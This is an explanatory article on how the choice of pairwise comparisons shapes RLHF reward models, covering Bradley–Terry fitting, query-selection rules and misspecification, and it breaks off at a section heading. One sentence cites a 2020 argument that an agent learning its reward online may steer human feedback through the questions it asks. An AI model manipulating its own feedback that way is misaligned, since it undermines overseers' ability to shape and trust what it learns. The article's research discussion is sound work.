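# How the choice of comparisons shapes a learned reward model

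## How comparisons become a reward, and who chooses them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the behaviour of another AI system. Developers build one when they want to train that system towards a goal nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a convincing backflip. They show raters two behaviours at a time, ask which is better, and fit the reward model until its scores reproduce the raters' answers. They then train the system, called the policy, to produce behaviour that scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is now a standard stage in training large language models.

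Raters can judge only a small fraction of the possible comparisons. If a policy produces 1,000 short video clips, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a rater who needs four seconds per pair can judge 900 in an hour. A person or program must therefore choose which pairs to show raters. These pairs are called queries. The choice affects the cost of labelling, but whether it also changes what the reward model learns to reward is disputed.

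### The training loop

One round of training has six steps.

1. The policy acts in its environment, or writes text, and leaves behind a stock of behaviour.
2. A program pairs up items from that stock. The pairs form the candidate pool.
3. A selection rule picks some of the pairs as queries. The plainest rule is random selection, which gives every pair the same chance.
4. Raters answer the queries.
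5. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree with the answers so far.
6. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour earns higher scores.

The adjusted policy behaves differently, so the next round starts from a different stock of behaviour and a different pool.

Raters could give scores instead of comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which scaled this loop up to modern neural networks, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when they watched simulated robots.

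### From answers to scores

Comparisons are votes, and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired contests. It assumes that the chance of one behaviour beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of behaviours A and B, then

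P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 per cent, a gap of 2 to about 88, and a gap of 5 to more than 99. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual answers probable. The standard measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single query is

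loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)],

where P is the predicted preference for A, and y is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and one half for a tie. Suppose the current gap is 1. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is correspondingly larger: training pushes on the gap in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the answer that did not come, which is 0.27 for the expected answer and 0.73 for the surprising one. When 73 raters in 100 choose A, the pushes in the two directions cancel at a gap of exactly 1, and the score settles there.

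If every rater picks A, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, so the scores would keep moving apart indefinitely without some safeguard. Christiano and colleagues used several, including the assumption that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This caps the predicted preference at 95 per cent and reflects that people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences, and comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other behaviours. Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores to an average of zero before training the policy on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, notes that for language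 models too, pairwise data identify only differences in reward. If no chain of queries connects two groups of behaviours, each group has its own arbitrary constant, and the raters' answers do not determine which group is better.

### A concrete case from 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the true score. For the games, they also blacked out the score on the screen. The raters, mostly contractors, watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the one in which "better things happen". They could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or press "can't tell", which dropped the pair from the data. Answers took three to five seconds on average. Each robot task used 700 human answers and each game used 5,500.

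The reward model scores single moments, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the sum of those scores over each clip. A robot clip lasted between 15 and 60 time steps, and a single click recorded a preference for the whole clip without indicating which moment was the reason for it.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the raters' answers, and trained the policy on the average of the models' rescaled scores. They also used the three models to choose which pairs to show the raters. A program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the raters would see, each model predicted the winner of every pair, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this version of ensemble disagreement crude, and in some tasks it did worse than random selection.

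The first 500 queries for each game, and the first quarter of the queries for each robot, used clips from an untrained policy with random settings. Later queries used clips from the policy as it improved, because a reward model trained only on early clips can reward the wrong behavior in a later policy. Queries became less frequent as training went on. With 700 answers, the robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 queries that took less than an hour of a person's time.

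### Where choice enters

The designers made the first decisions about what those contractors compared when they defined the pool of candidate clips. They set the length of the clips and the ten-to-one ratio of candidates to queries, and they drew the clips from the policy's own recent behaviour. If a mistake's consequences take a minute to show, raters cannot see them in a two-second clip, however well the clips are selected. For the games, the designers also discarded older comparisons and fitted the reward models to only the latest 3,000 answers, so that recent behaviour would carry enough weight.

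The selection rule then chose from the pairs the designers had allowed. It kept one in ten candidate pairs as a query, based on how much three networks disagreed about each pair. Contractors never saw this measure of disagreement, and the designers did not check it for each pair.

The policy also affected the comparisons, because it supplied the clips. If a robot never leaves the ground, there are no clips of landings, and raters cannot reward a good landing until there is one. Because the policy trains on scores that earlier answers produced, chance differences in the early queries can affect which behaviours are available to compare later. Any change in the policy's behaviour changes the pool of clips, so this can happen without the policy having anything like a motive.

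An experimenter can vary each of these influences while holding the others fixed. Changing the clip length alters the pool under every selection rule. Random selection removes the ensemble's influence but not the policy's.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Most selection rules more sophisticated than random sampling choose pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. This uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin. Nobody can say whether it will land heads or tails, and studying it longer does not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and information removes it. In the paper's example, someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

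Reward models have both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that started from the same language model and trained on the same comparisons, yet disagreed about the same responses, partly because there was too little data to determine the scores precisely. More labels would reduce that disagreement. Aleatoric uncertainty appears when several people label the same pair and disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with such labels and trains on the share of votes for each response instead of a single winner. If six raters in ten prefer the shorter of two answers, the best possible reward model predicts a 60 per cent chance that a rater will prefer it, and more labels will not make that prediction more certain.

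The variance of a rater's answer is the sum of an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predictions across plausible reward models, and an aleatoric part, which is the average variance that remains within each model. If three reward models all predict a 50 per cent preference for A, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If they instead predict 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the average prediction and the total variance are the same, but about 0.11 of the variance is epistemic. Uncertainty sampling, which looks for predictions near 50 per cent, treats the two cases alike if it uses only the average, whereas sampling by ensemble disagreement picks the second. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating this uncertainty, lists ensembles as the predominant approach.

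The line between the two kinds depends on what the developers record. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the data can explain what looked like pure noise. The same may be partly true of raters' disagreements. A six-to-four vote might become predictable if the developers also recorded who voted, or what each voter wanted the answer for.

### The same loop in language models

In current language-model training, the two behaviours are usually two responses to one prompt. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked for the name of South Africa's president. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that reply. The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single score. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the arbitrary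 constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and the comparisons do not determine whether a good poem scores higher than a good proof.

The loop is often shorter than in 2017, with many developers collecting one fixed set of comparisons and training on it once. Some skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy directly and scores a response by how much its probability has changed relative to a reference model. The choice of pairs matters there too, but a fixed dataset does not change as the policy does. Liu and colleagues point out that optimisation may lead the policy to responses that were rare or absent when the raters made their comparisons.

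The rater is often another AI model. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's written constitution to rank possible responses, and that these rankings can be used to train later versions of Claude. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project in which the open model gpt-oss-120b scored most candidate responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The developers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest, and discarded pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. The rater's scores therefore largely determined which responses were compared, and pairs of good answers of similar quality seldom reached the training data.

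*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) separates generating responses, choosing a pair and judging it. Thirty open-weight models each answer a prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs. An ensemble estimates each response's score and how uncertain that score is, a selection rule picks one pair, and a judge model rates both responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins, and the ensemble trains on the result before the next batch. Because the responses come from a fixed set of models, the policy that later trains on the data does not influence them as it learns. The paper also describes a shortcut that helped to train the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and labels the large model's response the winner without using a rater,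 so the designer's choice of pair also decides the label.

AI judges differ in their preferences, as people do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI judges and found that three favoured longer responses while the fourth did not, so a developer's choice of judge affects which responses are preferred. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the result instead. Liu and colleagues regard such verifiable rewards as a complement to comparisons, because a program cannot settle questions of tone or helpfulness.

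Researchers disagree about how much the choice of comparisons matters. On one view, well-chosen queries mainly help recover the intended reward from fewer labels. Melikidze and colleagues report results as good as those of fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. On another view, the mix of queries also affects what the reward model learns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting weights the error on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data. The most worrying view is that of Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), who argue in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that when an agent learns its reward while also maximising it, human feedback becomes something to optimise, and the agent may steer what it learns through the questions it asks.

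## The view that well-chosen comparisons recover the intended reward sooner

The argument for choosing queries carefully begins with the fact that one answer carries at most one bit of information, while a reward model can need many thousands of answers. Asking for demonstrations instead can also be difficult. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, point out that even experts often struggle to demonstrate a good movement on a robot with many joints.

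Random selection wastes many of these answers. If a reward model correctly gives one response a 99 per cent chance of winning, the rater's answer yields only about 0.08 bits on average. Comparing near-duplicates is also wasteful, because the rater's choice reveals almost nothing about what makes a response good. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The sampled responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but the paper's selection rule picked "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison.

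Advocates also think that selecting comparisons does not distort the scores a reward model learns. Suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 0, 1 and 2. One developer compares only A with B and B with C, and finds that 73 per cent of raters prefer the better response each time, which implies two gaps of 1. Another compares A with B and A with C, and finds that 73 and 88 per cent prefer the better response, which implies gaps of 1 and 2. Both arrive at the same scores. More generally, if the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences and the comparisons cover everything it has to learn, its estimates converge on the true scores as answers accumulate. The choice of comparisons affects only how much the estimates vary around those scores along the way.

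Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest recent saving. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters, updating it continuously as comparisons were judged. The model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and they queried the pair on which 100 small networks, attached to one shared reward model, disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000. Some of that gain came from the continuous updating, and the judgments came from a larger reward model rather than human raters. The paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons.

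### The selection rules

*Uncertainty sampling* needs only one reward model. If P is the predicted probability that the first item wins, the rule picks the pair with the highest entropy,

H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

Entropy is 1 bit when P is 50 per cent and 0 when the model is certain, so picking the pair with the highest entropy is the same as picking the pair with P closest to 50 per cent.

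*Ensemble disagreement* measures how much several reward models differ on a comparison. The simplest version records only which item each model scores higher. If a fraction p of the models score the first item higher, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 when all the models agree. This version ignores confidence, so two models that give the first item a 51 and a 49 per cent chance of being preferred count as fully disagreeing. Asghari and colleagues instead used the variance of the predicted probabilities, which is close to 0 in that case.

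*Expected information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. Computing this directly would mean refitting the model for every possible answer to every candidate. Fortunately, the information that an answer gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the answer, so the rule can use

information gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

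This is the same epistemic part of the uncertainty, measured in bits of entropy instead of variance. Active-learning researchers also call this rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It is common in robotics. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to pick pairs of trajectories.

*D-optimal design* comes from the statistics of planned experiments. It assumes that a score is a weighted sum of numerical features, such as the activations in a neural network's last layer. Learning the weights from comparisons is then, as Liu and colleagues note, a logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features. If d is that difference, the Fisher information matrix measures how tightly a set of queries pins down the weights:

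I = sum over queries of P(1 − P) d dᵀ.

The rule picks the set of queries whose matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. This discourages redundant queries. Suppose there are two features and every prediction is 50 per cent. If the items in both queries differ by 1 in the first feature alone, the determinant is 0, because the second weight remains unknown. If the items differ by 1 in the first feature in one query and by 1 in the second feature in the other, the determinant is 0.0625.

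*Thompson sampling* comes from the study of bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and tries to find the best while losing as little as possible. In a duelling bandit, the learner sees only which of two options won. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward function at random and takes the response it scores highest, then does the same with a second draw. The rater compares the two responses. Two poor responses are almost never paired, however uncertain their scores, because neither is likely to score highest under a plausible reward function. Ji, He and Gu, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, treat language-model alignment as a duelling bandit with the prompt as context. They prove a bound on the number of queries that grows as d²/Δ², where d is here the number of features and Δ is the gap in quality between the best response and the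 alternatives. A practical version of their method matched DPO with about half the queries.

### Three pairs and four reward models

These rules can select different pairs even from a tiny pool. Suppose four equally credible reward models predict, for each of three pairs, the chance that a rater will prefer the first item.

| Pair | Four predictions (%) | Average (%) | Entropy of average (bits) | Variance of votes | Information gain (bits) |
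|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 0.881 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 60, 60, 45, 45 | 52.5 | 0.998 | 0.250 | 0.016 |

Uncertainty sampling on the average prediction selects pair 1. Vote disagreement selects pair 3, where the models' votes are split two to two. Information gain and the variance of the predicted probabilities both select pair 2, where the variance is 0.12, compared with less than 0.01 for pair 3.

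Bayes' rule shows how each answer would change the four models' chances of being right, which all start at 25 per cent. On pair 2, the fourth model's chance falls to about 4 per cent if the rater prefers the first item and rises to 75 per cent if the rater prefers the second. On pair 3, if the rater prefers the first item, the models' chances move only to about 29 or 21 per cent. Because all four models consider both answers to pair 1 equally likely, neither answer would help identify the right model, even though this query looks the most uncertain.

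The table does not contain enough information for the other two rules. D-optimal design requires the features of each item, and Thompson sampling requires the responses that each model scores highest.

### Why moderate gaps are informative

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) argue that a good set of comparisons should cover many kinds of difference between responses and avoid pairs where the preferred response is obvious in advance. They draw an analogy to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either player is.

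This follows from the two factors of the Fisher information. P(1 − P) is largest when the scores are equal and shrinks quickly as they move apart. The other factor, d dᵀ, is zero for identical items and grows as they become more different. With a single feature of weight 1, the feature difference and the score gap are the same number g, and one query contributes g²P(1 − P), which is about 0.20 for a gap of 1, 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, and 0.17 for a gap of 5. The peak is near 2.4, where the better item wins about 92 per cent of the time.

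The tension eases when there are many features, because two responses can differ widely and still have similar scores. For example, a terse correct answer and a long, patient one might score similarly. The outcome of comparing them is uncertain, and it reveals a lot about the relative weight of brevity and explanation.

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing comparisons, using responses from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. Existing reward models served as the raters. Each round used 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt, and each rule selected 125 to 1,000 of those pairs. Reward models trained on pairs selected by D-optimal design, applied to the model's last layer, ranked unseen responses more accurately than those trained with the alternatives, and their results varied less from run to run. The alternatives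 included uncertainty sampling and a rule that compares the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores.

Comparing responses to different prompts made every rule more efficient, and helped uncertainty sampling most. Small batches with frequent retraining also helped D-optimal design. Biyik and colleagues explain that large batches are difficult because all the queries are chosen before any are answered, so the most informative ones may be nearly identical. They therefore select for variety as well as informativeness. The drawback of small batches is waiting. Participants in an earlier robot study had complained about how long each new query took to generate.

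D-optimal design depends on good features. Shen and colleagues suspect it works because quality is already close to a weighted sum of the features in a language model's internal representations. If the last layer does not represent some property that raters care about, no set of comparisons can give that property a weight.

### Learning only the differences that change behaviour

Learning every weight precisely may waste queries. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Selecting queries by information gain does not account for this. If a parameter matters to only a few unusual trajectories, uncertainty about it counts as much as uncertainty about a parameter that affects nearly all of them, so the method will use queries to reduce it.

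Their alternative asks the designer to supply a measure f(R, R′) of how well two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. It might check whether both rank a set of trajectories in the same order. The rule then favours queries after which any two reward functions that remain plausible should agree closely. If q is a possible answer to a query, the rule picks the query that maximises

sum over q of E[P(q | R) P(q | R′) f(R, R′)] / E[P(q | R)],

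where R and R′ are independent draws from the current beliefs. The product P(q | R) P(q | R′) is large when both functions predicted the answer, so the formula looks mostly at pairs of functions that the answer would leave standing. Once all the plausible functions rank the trajectories alike, further queries have no value, even if the exact weights are still unknown. Information gain is a special case in which f is the log probability of the parameters themselves.

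The designer can also choose the trajectories on which f is measured, which matters when a reward learned in one setting will be used in another. In one simulation, a robot arm learned from comparisons where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the learned reward then had to work for an arm of another make. In a second test, the reward model learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and had to judge comments on a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain in both, and in a purely synthetic test. The answers were simulated, and the reward functions had few parameters. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applied a similar idea in medicine. Its method chooses which outcomes clinicians should compare by how much the answer would reveal about a chosen quantity in the patients whose treatment is being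 decided.

This refinement strengthens the case for selecting comparisons because it saves queries by ignoring some reward differences. However, it requires the designer to know beforehand which differences will affect behaviour.

### A guarantee on the number of labels

Most of the evidence for selecting comparisons is experimental, but Zhao and Jun (2026) prove a bound in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. The bound is on the number of labels needed to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, with probability at least 1 − δ.

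Proponents of this view observe that uncertainty about a score gap matters only while the sign of the gap is in doubt. Suppose one gap plausibly lies between 1 and 5, and another between −0.2 and 0.3. The second needs a label because it could be positive or negative, while the first is positive across its whole range. A rule based only on the width of the range would select the first.

The difficulty of a whole pool then depends on the quantity

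ρ* = min over λ, max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ*)².

Here z is the difference in features for a pair, θ* is the true set of weights, λ is the share of labels given to each pair, and H(λ) is the Fisher information per label. The numerator is the variance of the gap estimate from one label's worth of information, and the denominator is the square of the true gap. Their ratio is roughly the number of labels needed for the noise to fall below the gap. The maximum selects the hardest pair, and the minimum selects the best division of the labels. Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels their procedure needs grows in proportion to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and additional startup terms. They also prove a lower bound for any procedure, which shows that this dependence on ρ* is close to the best possible when the true score gaps are not too large. The constant separating the two bounds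 is about 19 if no gap exceeds 5, and about 2,750 if gaps can reach 10.

A simpler greedy version selects the pair with the largest value of (uncertainty about the gap) − (size of the estimated gap). Zhao and Jun compare it with a rule that uses uncertainty alone, on a pool of d unrelated pairs that all have a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap ε. The uncertainty-only rule keeps sampling every pair until the hardest is settled, which takes about d/ε² labels. The greedy version stops sampling the easy pairs once they are settled, and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

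The guarantee rests on several conditions:

- The score gap is exactly a weighted sum of known features, and raters answer according to a known formula such as Bradley–Terry.
- The pool is finite and contains no exact ties.
- The developer knows a lower bound on how sensitive the raters' answers are to small changes in the score gap.
- After choosing its queries, the procedure asks all of them again and fits the final weights to the second set of answers.

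The last condition is needed because the confidence bound assumes that the queries were chosen independently of the answers used in the fit. Adaptive choice therefore complicates the statistics even when the reward model is correctly specified.

The constants are also very large. In a synthetic test with 15 features and 100 pairs, the theoretical procedure would need more than three million labels for its warm-up alone, by the paper's formula. The practical version that Zhao and Jun ran used 75. The theorem is therefore best read as an account of which pairs are worth labeling, since it gives no usable estimate of how many labels to collect. On real comparisons of language-model responses, the greedy rule predicted preferences better than D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling. D-optimal design improved quickly and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

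Zhao and Jun favour near-ties more strongly than Shen and colleagues do, because they aim to identify the better response in every pair. That may be the wrong goal for training a policy. A policy that chooses the worse of two nearly equal responses loses little reward, yet the number of labels needed to tell them apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between their rewards. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of the reward model affects the language model trained on it.

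### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

Every rule except plain uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design needs a set of plausible reward models, and training many neural networks is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids training many networks by using a Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the filter estimates the reward model's parameters, and each answer from a rater is a measurement.

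The full set of parameters is too large to track, so the method first trains a network on eight labelled pairs and records how its parameters change. It then extracts the 200 directions in which they vary most. The filter keeps a best guess, m, for the parameters' position along those directions, and a 200-by-200 covariance matrix, Σ, for the uncertainty in that guess. It updates both after each new answer.

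1. It predicts the probability ŷ of the answer from the current best guess.
2. It computes J, the sensitivity of that prediction to each of the 200 coordinates. J contains the familiar factor P(1 − P), so confident predictions have little sensitivity.
3. It computes the gain K = ΣJᵀ / (JΣJᵀ + V), where V is the assumed noise in the rater's answers. The gain is large where the filter is uncertain and the answer is informative.
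4. It moves the best guess to m + K(y − ŷ), where y is the actual answer, and reduces Σ in the directions that the answer informed.

The program can then draw 100 reward models from this distribution and compute the information gain of every candidate without having to retrain on old answers.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on twelve simulated control tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a hand twirling a pen. Each run used 60 queries with synthetic answers, some of them deliberately wrong. The filter was about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks and predicted held-out preferences better. It did about as well as a much slower method that samples the parameters of the last layer. In a smaller test on one walking task, its predicted probabilities also matched the observed frequencies most closely.

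It is less clear how much of this was due to choosing the queries. With the Kalman filter, selection by information gain was only slightly better than random selection, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble benefited much more from selection but still performed worse than the Kalman filter. Policies trained on the various reward models performed about equally well, even though some of the models predicted preferences much better than others. The experiment is strong evidence for a way to represent uncertainty with less compute, and weaker evidence that active selection improves the final policy.

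### What the case takes for granted

Every choice of queries is guaranteed to lead to the same reward only if the reward model is correctly specified and raters answer as it assumes. *Asking Smarter Questions* notes that the usual formula assumes a rater weighs everything relevant to the reward, although a particular query may draw attention to some features and away from others. Different raters may also want different things. When Zhou and Biyik used preferences from a crowd of people, none of their methods predicted those preferences well, and active selection did not beat random selection for any method. If no setting of the parameters fits all the answers, the mix of queries affects which errors the fitted model makes. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that an AI judge's errors may balance out over an ordinary set of comparisons but stop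 balancing out once a selection rule changes the mix.

The rules also depend on sound estimates of uncertainty. If all four models in the earlier example gave the first item a 95 per cent chance of winning, the information gain would be zero and the votes unanimous. The pair would be ranked last even if every rater would prefer the second item. A rule based on disagreement can find an error only if at least one of the models does not share it. The Kalman filter has a similar weakness, because its performance is sensitive to the noise levels that the developer sets in advance.

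Finally, the candidate pool must include comparisons that reveal the differences that matter. Zhao and Jun prove that if some change to the weights leaves the predicted answer to every query unchanged, no number of labels can reveal it. Robotics researchers can sometimes generate new trajectories to fill such a gap, but most language-model methods choose from existing responses. In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the rule compared 120 possible pairs for each prompt, all built from sixteen responses by the current policy.

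## The view that the mix of comparisons helps decide what is learned

When the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the raters' preferences, selecting comparisons does more than reduce the number of labels needed. Training must then trade some errors against others, and the result depends on the mix of comparisons. Collecting more labels does not remove this dependence, which remains even when every win rate is known exactly. On this view, the selection rule helps define the objective, as do the raters and their instructions.

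### How the loss weights each pair

Suppose a share w of all queries compares one particular pair. Raters prefer the first response with frequency p, and the reward model predicts q. With unlimited answers, this pair adds the following amount to the cross-entropy loss:

w × [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

The bracket is the sum of two quantities. One is the entropy of the raters' answers, which depends only on p, so no choice of scores can change it. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from the truth:

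KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Adding up all the pairs gives

loss = constant + sum over pairs of w × KL(p‖q).

Pukdee and colleagues showed in their weighting theorem that training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the raters' preferences when each pair is weighted by its share w of the comparisons. They call these shares the comparison distribution.

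If some set of scores makes q equal p everywhere, every divergence is zero whatever the weights, so selection does no harm to a correctly specified model with adequate coverage. If no set of scores fits, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and the weights determine how much each error adds to the loss, with errors on pairs that nobody compares adding nothing.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the misspecified case on synthetic data with 16 items. They trained one reward model on answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another on answers altered so that no set of scores could reproduce them. The best-fitting scores were the same for both. After 131,072 answers, both models had come close to those scores, but the average error in predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the first and 6.6 for the second. This confirms that more answers do not remove the misfit.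 The experiment did not vary the mix of comparisons, so it does not measure how much a different mix would have changed the scores.

### When no set of scores fits

One way to detect misspecification is to add up the log odds around a loop of comparisons. If raters prefer X to Y with probability p, the log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), which the Bradley–Terry model equates with the gap between the two scores. Under the model, the log odds from X to Y, Y to Z, and Z back to X must sum to zero because the score gaps cancel. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when chains of comparisons connect all the responses, some set of scores fits the log odds exactly if and only if every loop sums to zero.

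Scores can pass this test and still be wrong. The same paper points out that a habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats can fit a set of scores perfectly, even if it doesn't match what raters would conclude after careful thought.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a group of raters may not follow the Bradley–Terry model even if each rater does. The way developers build the data can cause the same problem. Pukdee and colleagues show that exact scores exist whenever the winning and losing responses are drawn independently for a given prompt, but warn that this condition may fail badly if someone writes the winner by editing the loser.

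The reward model may also be too limited to represent perfectly consistent preferences. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. DPO scores a response by how much the policy's probability for it has changed, so the three responses can only receive scores of approximately α, −α and 0.

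If almost every query compares the first response with the third, the best fit is α = 1. This reproduces the gap between those two but ranks the first response above the second, which is actually the best. The trained policy then produces the best response less often than before training. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, α is about −0.43 and the second response ranks highest. Language models are far more flexible than this toy policy, but they have far more possible responses than parameters.

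*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about reward models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Such a model can rank X below Y even when every rater prefers X to Y. The same weights are used for every comparison, so the fit favours the kinds of difference that appear in many queries or have large effects on the loss.

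### Three responses and five mixes

A small example shows how the mix of comparisons can change the ranking. Half the raters rank three responses B, A, C from best to worst, 40 per cent rank them A, C, B, and 10 per cent rank them B, C, A. So A beats B in 40 per cent of their comparisons, A beats C in 90 per cent, and B beats C in 60 per cent.

No set of scores matches all three rates. The first rate implies that A scores 0.41 below B, and the third that B scores 0.41 above C. A and C should therefore have equal scores, and raters should split evenly between them, but 90 per cent prefer A.

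At the best fit, moving any single score up or down slightly does not change the loss. This gives one condition for each response:

sum over its opponents of w × (observed win rate − predicted win rate) = 0.

With only three responses, each response appears in two pairs. The errors in the predicted win rates for those two pairs, weighted by how often raters see each pair, must cancel. The weighted error is therefore the same size on all three pairs, so if raters see one pair half as often as another, the error in its predicted win rate is twice as large.

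When all pairs are equally common and C's score is set to zero, A scores about 1.17 and B about 1.03. Each predicted win rate is off by just under 14 percentage points. The table shows how the results change with the frequency of A–C comparisons when the other two pairs remain equally common.

| A–C queries per A–B query | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Predicted: A beats B (actual 40%) | Predicted: A beats C (actual 90%) |
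|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 0 | 57% | 82% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 0 | 54% | 76% |
| 1/2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1/4 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0 | 47% | 64% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 40% | 50% |

Every row uses the same rater opinions and assumes unlimited answers. B ranks above A when the A–C pair is less than half as common as each of the other pairs. If nobody compares A with C, A and C tie, even though nine in ten raters prefer A to C.

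Uncertainty sampling tends to undersample the pair A and C. Each answer about that pair carries only 0.47 bits of information, compared with 0.97 bits for each of the other pairs, so a rule using the true win rates would rank it last.

In practice, a selection rule can use only the reward model's predictions. After a first batch with equal numbers of each pair, those predictions are 54 per cent for A–B, 74 for B–C and 76 for A–C. Strict uncertainty sampling therefore selects the A–B pair, and keeps selecting it because its prediction remains the closest to 50 per cent. B's score passes A's once A–B comparisons are more than one and a half times as common as those of each other pair. In the long run, the scores approach 1.31 for B, 0.91 for A and 0 for C.

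### The link to Borda scores

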